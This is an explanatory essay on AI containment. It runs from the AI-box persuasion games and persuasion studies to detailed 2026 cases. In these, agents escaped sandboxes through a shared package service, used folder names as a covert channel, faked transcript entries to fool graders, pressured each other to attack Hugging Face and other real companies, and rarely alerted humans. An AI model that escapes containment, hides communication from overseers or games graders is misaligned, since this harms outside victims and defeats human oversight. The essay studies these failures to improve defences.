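Many people who hear that an AI might recruit its guards reply that a guard can simply say no. Yudkowsky heard this so often that in 2002 he began to test it, offering to play the AI himself. In an email that July, he wrote that people kept telling him they could not imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say that would change their minds.

### Two hours and ten dollars

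Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment is played in a private text chat. One person plays a confined AI and another plays its gatekeeper, who has to keep talking for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the person playing the AI pays a sum agreed beforehand. The players may reveal who won, but never what they said.

According to the page where Yudkowsky published the rules, he played the first game against Nathan Russell in March 2002, for $10, and the second against David McFadzean in July, for $20. Both let him out. Yudkowsky told a mailing list afterwards that the second game went into overtime and took about four hours.

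The players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky later wrote a fuller protocol, which he said he had followed voluntarily in both games. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release the AI. A gatekeeper who accepts blueprints that a real AI could use to escape has not yet lost. The AI player controls what happens in the fiction, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both must treat the cure as real. The gatekeeper may be illogical, drop out of character or refuse every argument, but may not walk away or consult a friend.

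Yudkowsky played three more games after people began offering to pay thousands of dollars if he got out. He reports in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he won the first and lost the next two, which brought his record to three wins in five games. He stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose. He has said only that his method involved no clever trick and that he did it "the hard way".

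Justin Corwin ran a longer series of 26 games, with no time limit and with subjects he approached himself. LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* reports that both men got out in many games but not all, and gives no count of Corwin's wins.

Later players had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player called Tuxedage reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI in 2013. The titles of Tuxedage's other posts that year record three losses. The gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* had no money at stake and lived with the opponent. The gatekeeper in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* found the game uninteresting. A reader commented that a gatekeeper could give the same refusal to every offer and would then only have to sit through two hours of boredom.

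### What the games are evidence for

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they do show that a gatekeeper's confidence is no guarantee. Two people said they could not imagine being persuaded, and he then persuaded both of them over a text link. Being unable to think of a convincing argument doesn't mean that none exists.

The games are too few and the gatekeepers too unrepresentative to show how often a guard would give in. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample of possible guards, three wins in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. But Yudkowsky at first played only people who advocated boxing and were sure they would resist, and later played people who were curious and could afford to lose the money. Nobody has kept a reliable tally of other people's games either. Tuxedage thought at one point that only Yudkowsky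 and Tuxedage had ever won as the AI, but Corwin had also won.

The small stakes probably helped the AI player. A gatekeeper who gives in loses ten dollars, while a real guard could lose a job or much more. Yudkowsky's two defeats came in a series of three games with thousands of dollars at stake, which fits this explanation, but three games are too few to settle it. Hal Finney, a reader of the mailing list, wondered how committed the first gatekeepers had been and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He suggested that other people question gatekeepers in public before a game, and Yudkowsky liked the idea.

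These doubts cannot be resolved because the transcripts are secret. Yudkowsky defended the secrecy by arguing that people who read a transcript would tell themselves the argument would not have worked on them. This is a fair point, since the person playing the AI chooses arguments to suit the gatekeeper. But without the transcripts, nobody can check whether the winning argument depended on the gatekeeper knowing that it was a game.

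Other features of the game made the AI's task harder than it would be in reality. A human played the AI, usually for a few hours, and could not use tricks or real bribes. A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky. The games are therefore weak evidence in both directions. At most, they support the conclusion that a laboratory should not rely on one person's resolve.

Another reason for caution is that an AI may need to persuade its gatekeeper only temporarily, if a single decision is enough to release it. In one of Tuxedage's games, the losing gatekeeper was later asked whether they still stood by the decision to release the AI. They said no, and described having gone through a phase of wanting to let it out.

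### What a captive could say

The simplest appeal is a promise. The LessWrong Wiki lists offers of wealth, power and intelligence, and the claim that the AI needs outside resources to cure all diseases. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), which considers an AI built from code in an alien message, gives the example of a guard whose daughter is dying of cancer. A guard has good reason to doubt such promises, because the AI no longer needs to keep them once it is free. The guard could ask for the cure first, but then somebody has to make it and give it to people, and it may have effects other than curing them.

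An AI might also claim that only it can prevent a catastrophe, perhaps one caused by a less careful laboratory's AI. Or it might predict a disaster, wait for it to happen, and then tell the guard that it could have saved the victims. This would be harder to dismiss than a promise because the guard would have seen the prediction come true. However, a correct forecast is evidence of the AI's ability and gives the guard little information about its intentions.

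An appeal to pity gives the guard a reason to release the AI that does not depend on trusting it to do anything. *Interstellar communication* describes a captive AI that says it is in incredible pain because of small errors in the construction of its box. If the AI may be conscious, a decent person has to take this seriously. Operators could prepare by giving the guard an alternative to releasing the AI, such as pausing it and calling in people who can investigate.

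In the strangest appeal, the AI threatens to create millions of conscious copies of the guard, each in exactly the guard's present situation, and torture them for thousands of years unless the guard releases it. With a million copies, the guard's chance of being the original would be about one in a million, so self-interest would seem to favour giving in. LessWrong Wiki calls this speculative. To do it, the AI would need a detailed model of the guard's mind and enough computing power to run the copies, and the operators control how much computing power it gets. It would also gain nothing by carrying out the threat after a refusal, and if it expects guards to ignore such threats, it has no reason to make them.

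The AI needs none of these appeals if the guard follows its advice without fully understanding it, as Alice does in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. A program or a repair procedure could do what the guard wanted and also open a way out. This may well be the easiest route for a real AI, and Yudkowsky's protocol excludes it. The model that invented identities in the summer of 2026 to get malicious code approved was attempting something similar.

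Tuxedage thought emotional manipulation was the key to winning and recommended writing a script in advance, to give the gatekeeper no time to think. Controlled studies of AI persuasion, mostly about politics, point to a different method.

### Facts at high speed

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant rated a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Under average conditions, the AI shifted opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among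 people who initially disagreed.

The most effective instruction was to give facts and evidence. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well, and giving the models information about the listener added less than one point. This last result is mildly reassuring, since many people fear that an AI would find a guard's particular weakness. But the models had only a short profile of each listener, whereas a confined AI might talk with the same guard for months. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the AI's checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

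*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift in opinion, in points, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

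| Persuaders | Shift achieved by people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Debaters who returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could see what the AI would have said in their place, still trailed it by 4.1 points. When the researchers estimated each persuader's performance separately, none of the 275 people outperformed the AI.

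The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. So its advantage seems to come from how many claims it can fit into a conversation. The participants could barely tell the accurate claims from the false ones.

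When the researchers asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading limits how much AI can shift public opinion, but a gatekeeper may change their mind only after letting the AI out, as Tuxedage's did.

### From an opinion to a broken rule

Releasing an AI is a much bigger step than changing an answer on a survey. The survey participants had no duty to keep their opinions, no training in resisting persuasion, no colleagues watching, and nothing to lose by changing their minds. If a guard's willingness to release the AI started at 2 on a 100-point scale, a shift of 13 points would raise it only to 15, which is still far from release. But people vary around the average, and an AI that can approach many of them needs to persuade only the most susceptible. If one person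 in a thousand would give in, an AI that talks to a thousand people chosen at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one.

A few experiments have measured behaviour as well as opinion. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. The AI was about three times as effective, but it was asking people to do something kind that cost them at most £1. Narayanan and Kapoor discount tests with such low stakes.

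*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) comes a little closer to a guard's situation because the persuader could be trying to deceive. People answering quiz questions for money talked with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade them. Claude was more persuasive, whether it argued for right or wrong answers, and this changed what people earned. Participants complied less over repeated rounds once they saw that the AI was unreliable. A guard who catches an AI in a lie should likewise become harder to fool, but an AI could avoid making the guard wary by giving honest advice for a year and then lying only once.

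Inferring behaviour from opinions is also risky. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated, and in which conversations packed with information did less to move people to political action. None of these experiments tested whether a trained guard could be persuaded to break a serious rule. They make it plausible that a current model could outperform a skilled human in the AI's role, but they do not show how often either would succeed against a guard with something to lose.

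They are even weaker evidence about how persuasive a superintelligence would be. In the 2025 study, models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive, and how developers refined a model afterwards could matter more. If that trend continued, persuasiveness would rise slowly. But the models in the study all persuaded in much the same way, by supplying information, and a superintelligence might find a better way.

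### More guards and fewer keys

The finding about speed suggests a simple precaution: limit how much a confined AI may write and how fast. But this would only reduce today's models to about the persuasiveness of champion debaters, and people have won the box game without any advantage in speed. A compulsory delay before a guard's decision takes effect would also help, by giving the guard time to reconsider and colleagues time to object. Yudkowsky's protocol rules out both.

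Requiring several guards to agree before the AI is released helps more, if they judge independently. If an AI has a 10% chance of persuading each of three guards, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading all of them. But if any one of them can release it, the extra guards raise its chance of escape to 27%. Like Turchin's layers, the guards may fail together, because an argument that works on everyone would persuade any number of them. A 2011 forum post, *AI in a box*, proposes choosing guards with fervent and opposed beliefs, so that no single conviction can sway them all, and letting the AI speak to them only as a group. If it spoke to them separately, it could tell each guard that the others were about to give in. Yudkowsky suggested testing several kinds of committee but never ran the tests.

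Prisons offer some practical experience. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum thread started by Byzantine Laser, one participant noted that many prisoners presumably argue for their release but very few get out that way, because prisons have checks and penalties and no single jailer decides. Another noted that prison psychologists talk to inmates all the time but never hold the keys. Byzantine Laser proposed the same for AI, with its outside connections controlled by people who have little or no contact with it, so that the person who talks to the AI couldn't release it even if completely won over.

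Separating the people who talk to the AI from those who hold the keys has limits too. One objection in the thread was that a guard without keys can still run the AI's program on a computer with internet access, or follow advice that seems harmless. Anyone who acts on the AI's output could let it out in this way. The institution may also choose to release the AI, with all the required signatures, because its leaders or the public have come to want what it offers. *Interstellar communication* imagines a cult forming around an AI that promises salvation, and perhaps a majority of the population in favour of letting it out.

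AI guards could read every message without tiring, and could think fast enough to weaken Vinge's argument from speed. They could also protect the human guards. *LLM Wardens* (2026) examines using a third-party AI to monitor conversations for signs of hostile persuasion. But an AI guard reads text written by the prisoner, and may be persuaded by arguments that would not move a person. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a model's stated reasoning could mislead an AI monitor that relied on it. If the guard and the prisoner are versions of the same model, one argument might work on every copy of the guard.

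Babcock and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion from the box games. They suggest that operators should not let an untrusted AI hold two-way conversations at all once it passes some level of intelligence, and should handle even its log files with great care once it passes a still higher level. They do not say where those levels lie, and an AI that wanted to keep talking would have a reason to appear less capable than it is.

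## How OpenAI's test agents got out in July 2026

OpenAI's agents got out through a software service that connected their sandboxes to the internet, without having to win over a gatekeeper. They then broke into another company, Hugging Face. This is the best-documented failure of AI containment so far. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, 2026. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reconstructs what the agents did from their messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Hugging Face has also described the attack from its side.

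### Separate sandboxes, one shared service

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI has to break into a program through a specific flaw and bring back a hidden string of text, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products. About 95% of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate. The other agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

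Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI intended the agents to work alone. However, the sandboxes shared a package service, JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory could download packages from the internet, so every agent's isolation depended on it. OpenAI had tested this arrangement beforehand and thought it was sound.

### Notes in May, alarms in June and July

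On May 8, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but the attempt left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and realised that other agents might be able to read what it wrote there. It left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly with the help of what they had read.

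OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were going online without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. According to OpenAI, the staff who investigated found that ExploitGym agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other systems. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before.

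On July 4, the agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that it stopped working. After an alert on July 5, staff found signs that someone had taken it over. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. The next day they started a fresh copy, which also erased the message board. The leaders who handled the incident did not know about the board, which colleagues had found eight days earlier, or see how much it mattered that agents were communicating. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

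### From the package service to Hugging Face

The repair held for less than two days. Agents tried and failed to reach outside addresses through the new Artifactory on July 6, but one reached a public website shortly after midnight Universal Time on July 8. Later that day the agents had a new message board. OpenAI had taken away the credentials they used to write files, but Artifactory still let them create folders, so they put their messages in the folder names, a covert channel of the kind Lampson described.

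On July 9, two agents independently broke out of their containers and took control of the virtual machines around them. One then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through Artifactory. The same day, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as their base outside OpenAI. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

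Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose some of their secrets. By that afternoon, agents were running commands there. They went from a single compromised process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on a total of 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never went into use.

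*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's technical timeline of the attack. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and July 13, or one every 22 seconds on average. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test. The agents were looking for ways to pass the test, and many had been given tasks that nobody could solve honestly.

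Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13, but the attack had already faded. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect some outside process killed them, but do not know what it was. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so the agents were probably stopped by luck and not by a containment measure.

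### How OpenAI found out

On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out an attack from start to finish. Hugging Face had detected the attack with help from its own AI tools, but did not know whose system it was. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data.

By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used them to regain administrator access. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, according to OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool, and broke out of a container and took control of the machine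 running it.

The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Willison points out that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible, because Hugging Face had already revoked credentials after the attackers used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI's alert came six days after Hugging Face shut the attackers out, and eleven and a half days after an agent first reached the internet from the rebuilt service. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

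OpenAI needed time to find everything it wanted to switch off, even on its own hardware. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, then found another version still running on July 29. OpenAI, Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues report no case of an agent copying its own weights out. But OpenAI does not expressly rule this out, and the outside investigators did not examine how far the break-ins went.

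### What the agents gained by communicating

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, roughly ten a minute. At one every ten seconds without a break, a person would have needed eight days to read them all.

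The board also gave the agents a memory that outlasted any one of them. The agent that started the board was running out of its computing budget when a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first handed over its notes, and the second later assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents left scripts that, after the agents had finished, would report on how the test was graded. The board therefore broke the no-memory condition of Lampson's total isolation.

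The agents also took risks for each other. Those near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tests, sometimes after others pressured them. This makes a group harder to contain than a single agent, because an agent that sacrifices its own test in a failed attempt can still tell the others what went wrong.

Their behaviour is also a reason to be wary of using AIs as guards. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it, although many had written in their reasoning that it was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered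 alerting a human, but none did so.

These agents had no assignment to guard anything, and most were copies of one model that had learned in training to work with others. An AI trained to report misconduct might do better. The agents did show some restraint towards people. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it.

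### Which layers failed

The basic mistake was to connect sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI's controls blocked agents' direct internet traffic, but they could not stop an agent from reaching the internet through a service it was allowed to use. Fixing that service one flaw at a time was unlikely to work. Willison (2026) noted that the release notes for a new version of Artifactory credited OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities.

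Agents also broke out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machine. There they could replace part of the system that carried out their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All of these were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic grader they expected, not people. OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with what the outside investigators found in the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

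OpenAI was already using AI to monitor many agents' chains of thought, but not those of the agents in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after improving its monitors with hindsight.

An extra day's warning might not have helped, because OpenAI had already had two weeks' warning. Its ordinary security tools raised alarms on June 27 and July 5, and its staff correctly traced the first to the agents. But OpenAI lacked a rule that such a finding stops the test, and a way to pass the finding to the people who would later decide whether to restart.

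### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes and cut off their outbound connections. OpenAI says its new design requires risky code to run in a virtual machine with two independent layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of servers. An agent that takes over a machine should not be able to change either layer. OpenAI is also adding decoys that trigger an alarm, and using its own models to look for ways through the barriers.

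These changes follow the old advice to use several independent layers, but they do not create an air gap. Some sandboxes may still use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages, and OpenAI can allow other sandboxes to fetch live pages through it. If that service has a flaw that the other layers do not stop, agents could escape through it as they did through Artifactory.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work. This would have been much faster than July's eleven and a half days. But an hour is still a long time for agents like these, which had Hugging Face's production credentials on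 their message board 26 minutes after the first leak, so OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown.

OpenAI also paused part of its training while it strengthened its research systems, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. In later experiments, agents that ran with the instructions and software of the company's public products were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. That is encouraging for ordinary use, but less so for a test with tens of thousands of agents, since a single agent was enough to start the message board.

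### How far the evidence can be trusted

OpenAI is the main source of information about its own failure. The security expert Marcus Hutchins called the company's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. A company that sells AI may benefit from a story about how powerful its models are. But the August report also includes many embarrassing details, such as the decision not to stop the test in June. Hugging Face also independently confirmed the central facts.

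The outside investigators had unusually good access, with more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and six days at OpenAI's offices. They could trace all but one of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their collection. But OpenAI set the scope of their work, which ended on July 13 and left out the earlier training runs, the later attack on OpenAI, the safeguards and the company's response. The evidence about missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

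There was far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. Several kinds of records support the broad sequence of events well, but the exact counts and the descriptions of what agents were thinking are less certain.

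### What the case means for each position

Yampolskiy sees the escape as confirmation of his view. His strongest evidence comes from the days after July 5, when OpenAI closed every route it knew of and the agents soon found another. But the new route was in a service that OpenAI had deliberately connected to the internet. The agents also used familiar means, such as software flaws and exposed passwords, so the case does not support Yudkowsky's idea of attacks that people cannot conceive of.

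People who expect a container to hold long enough to be useful can reply that OpenAI's was badly built. It failed at least four of the six requirements that Babcock and colleagues published in 2016: it had unintended channels, the agents could falsify part of the record, material from one test survived into another, and agents in simultaneous tests could communicate. The case therefore provides little evidence about a container that meets all six, but it is evidence against relying on people to act on alarms. Unlike tripwires, OpenAI's alarms only informed staff, who let one test continue and restarted others two days after finding that agents had taken over Artifactory.

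The case best fits the view that escape is an ordinary engineering and institutional problem. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods would have prevented the attack, and the details support this, since the agents would have lost their main way out without a shared service that could reach the internet. But this only shows how to stop agents like these, which were far from superintelligent and made little effort to hide. They gave themselves away by probing the network in June, crashing Artifactory in July and using credentials in unusual ways two weeks later. A more capable AI that wanted to escape would have good reason to avoid all three, and its operators might not get even the two weeks' warning OpenAI had.

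## Whether developers will build the cage and keep it closed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had to find a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. In most of the year's other cases, the AI needed no such flaw because its operators had left a way out open, by mistake or on purpose. Even a cage strong enough to hold a superintelligence would not contain it if the operators left the cage open.

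| Case in 2026 | State of the cage | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview, reported in April | Broken, on instruction | An exploit the model devised |
| Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in tests built by Irregular, a security company | Never closed | An internet connection left on by mistake |
| Models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the UK AI Security Institute, July | Deliberately opened | Internet access granted for the task |
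| Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, August | Never fully closed | A list of permitted websites |
| OpenAI training run, September | Broken | A gap in a network filter |
| OpenAI research model, reported in November | The model tried to break it | Network code the model wrote itself |

### Cages nobody had closed

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the July escape, Anthropic began looking for similar cases of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents, all in exercises where an AI has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. Claude was told in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's test environment was connected because of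 a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded the target was real and stopped.

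Anthropic's first search had missed some runs. While collecting records for METR in August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other case as serious as these four. Anthropic now blames the models' recklessness and biased reasoning as well as the open connection. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

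The models mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Yet for months, neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed that the tests were connected to the internet, and the first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the attacks either. The first three incidents found involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that ran 1,000 such tests a day would have a run that attacked a real organisation about every three and a half weeks.

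Irregular's environment also let out other companies' models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during Irregular's testing, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Meta's model altered the internal systems of a company Meta did not name, and Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. One supplier's mistake had let out models from three competing developers, so the developers' risks of an escape were far from independent.

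Frontier Security, an American start-up, brought the Moonshot case to light while testing how well Kimi K3 could defend computer systems. The sandbox blocked most websites but allowed a few that supply software, including GitHub, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！* (2026). Kimi K3 found that it could reach GitHub, copied the test's public code from there and read the answers. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the model did not hack anyone.

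Frontier Security said Kimi K3 lacked the safeguards of its competitors. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which wrote the sandbox software, said users were responsible for configuring it. Frontier replied that it had used the default settings (衡宇, 2026, *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案*). Moonshot declined to comment. Each organisation could therefore treat securing the sandbox as someone else's job. Kimi K3's weights are also public, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without a sandbox.

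### A door opened on purpose

AISI, which tests AI models for the British government, had a more serious incident of its own in July. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, and gave them internet access so they could download tools and work as a real attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, which took place in 10 of the runs. Nine of those were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), and the other was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

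In the case CBS News reported, one agent invented identities to get malicious code approved. An agent also left public messages on GitHub offering help to others working on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. The later agents ran in separate sandboxes, but a shared public website can serve as a message board, as OpenAI's package service did.

AISI noticed the activity on July 28, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had opened the connection itself, so no agent had broken out of its sandbox. It had considered the connection an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

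### Barriers that gave way

Some barriers did fail while they were in place. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a test in which an early version of the model was told to escape a sandbox that could reach only a few services and to message the researcher in charge. The model devised a multi-step exploit, gained general internet access and emailed the researcher. Without being asked, it also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. The escape itself shows that the model was able to get out, but not that it was inclined to, because it was following instructions.

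OpenAI strengthened its barriers after the July attack, but containment failed again on September 20. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. In its safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch also failed. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models,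 its second such pause in three months.

In November, Kovacs (2026) reported another OpenAI case in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*. When the relay that handled a research model's network traffic failed, the model wrote its own network code and probed cloud services for a way to the internet. OpenAI has observed a similar change in another model, which often kept trying when it met a barrier, whereas its predecessors stopped and returned to the user. Owners can therefore no longer assume that a gap will stay harmless just because no earlier model used it.

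### Why owners leave cages open

Agents need other people's software, which explains OpenAI's package service, the list of permitted sites in Kimi K3's sandbox and AISI's open connection. Some tasks, such as the September task of searching the web, also need outside data. Customers want agents that can browse, use accounts and work inside a company's systems, and a developer that tests agents only in isolation learns less about how they will behave in those conditions. A hacking test without the usual tools may also make a model look less dangerous than it is.

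Isolation is also expensive. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its stricter security caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. A competitor that skips monitoring could therefore run about 20% more agents for the same money. Military rivalry may add to the pressure to loosen containment.

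Most of the damage from an escape may fall on outsiders, which weakens a developer's reason to pay for containment. Suppose that better isolation costs a company $200 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a serious escape from 5% to 1%, and that an escape would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. The expected saving is 4% of $10 billion, or $400 million a year, which is twice the price of the isolation. But the company's own share of that saving is only $40 million, so it would lose $160 million a year by paying for the isolation. These figures are invented, but a developer's financial interest will differ from the public's whenever outsiders bear most of the harm.

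The kind of liability Kapoor and Narayanan want would close this gap by making the company pay for all the damage. But it works only up to the amount the company or its insurer can pay, so it would do little against an escape that could ruin a whole economy, and it would do nothing if no courts survived to enforce it.

### What the laboratories changed

Developers have accepted delays to keep their models isolated. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company also paused the riskier training environments of unreleased models for several weeks, and that some were still on hold at the end of August. The company admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

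It now has an automatic detector that blocks a suspected escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must by default cut off all connections except the one to the model itself, and check that they are cut before each evaluation. They must also let the model try to break out under close supervision. Finally, they must confirm that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around it.

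Anthropic had made an even larger effort before it knew of any incident. In April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and stopped work on most new product features. By early summer most of the teams had met their targets. But Anthropic overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside companies' environments, where all four incidents happened. It was willing to give up a good deal of other work, yet it failed to check a connection that a simple test would have revealed.

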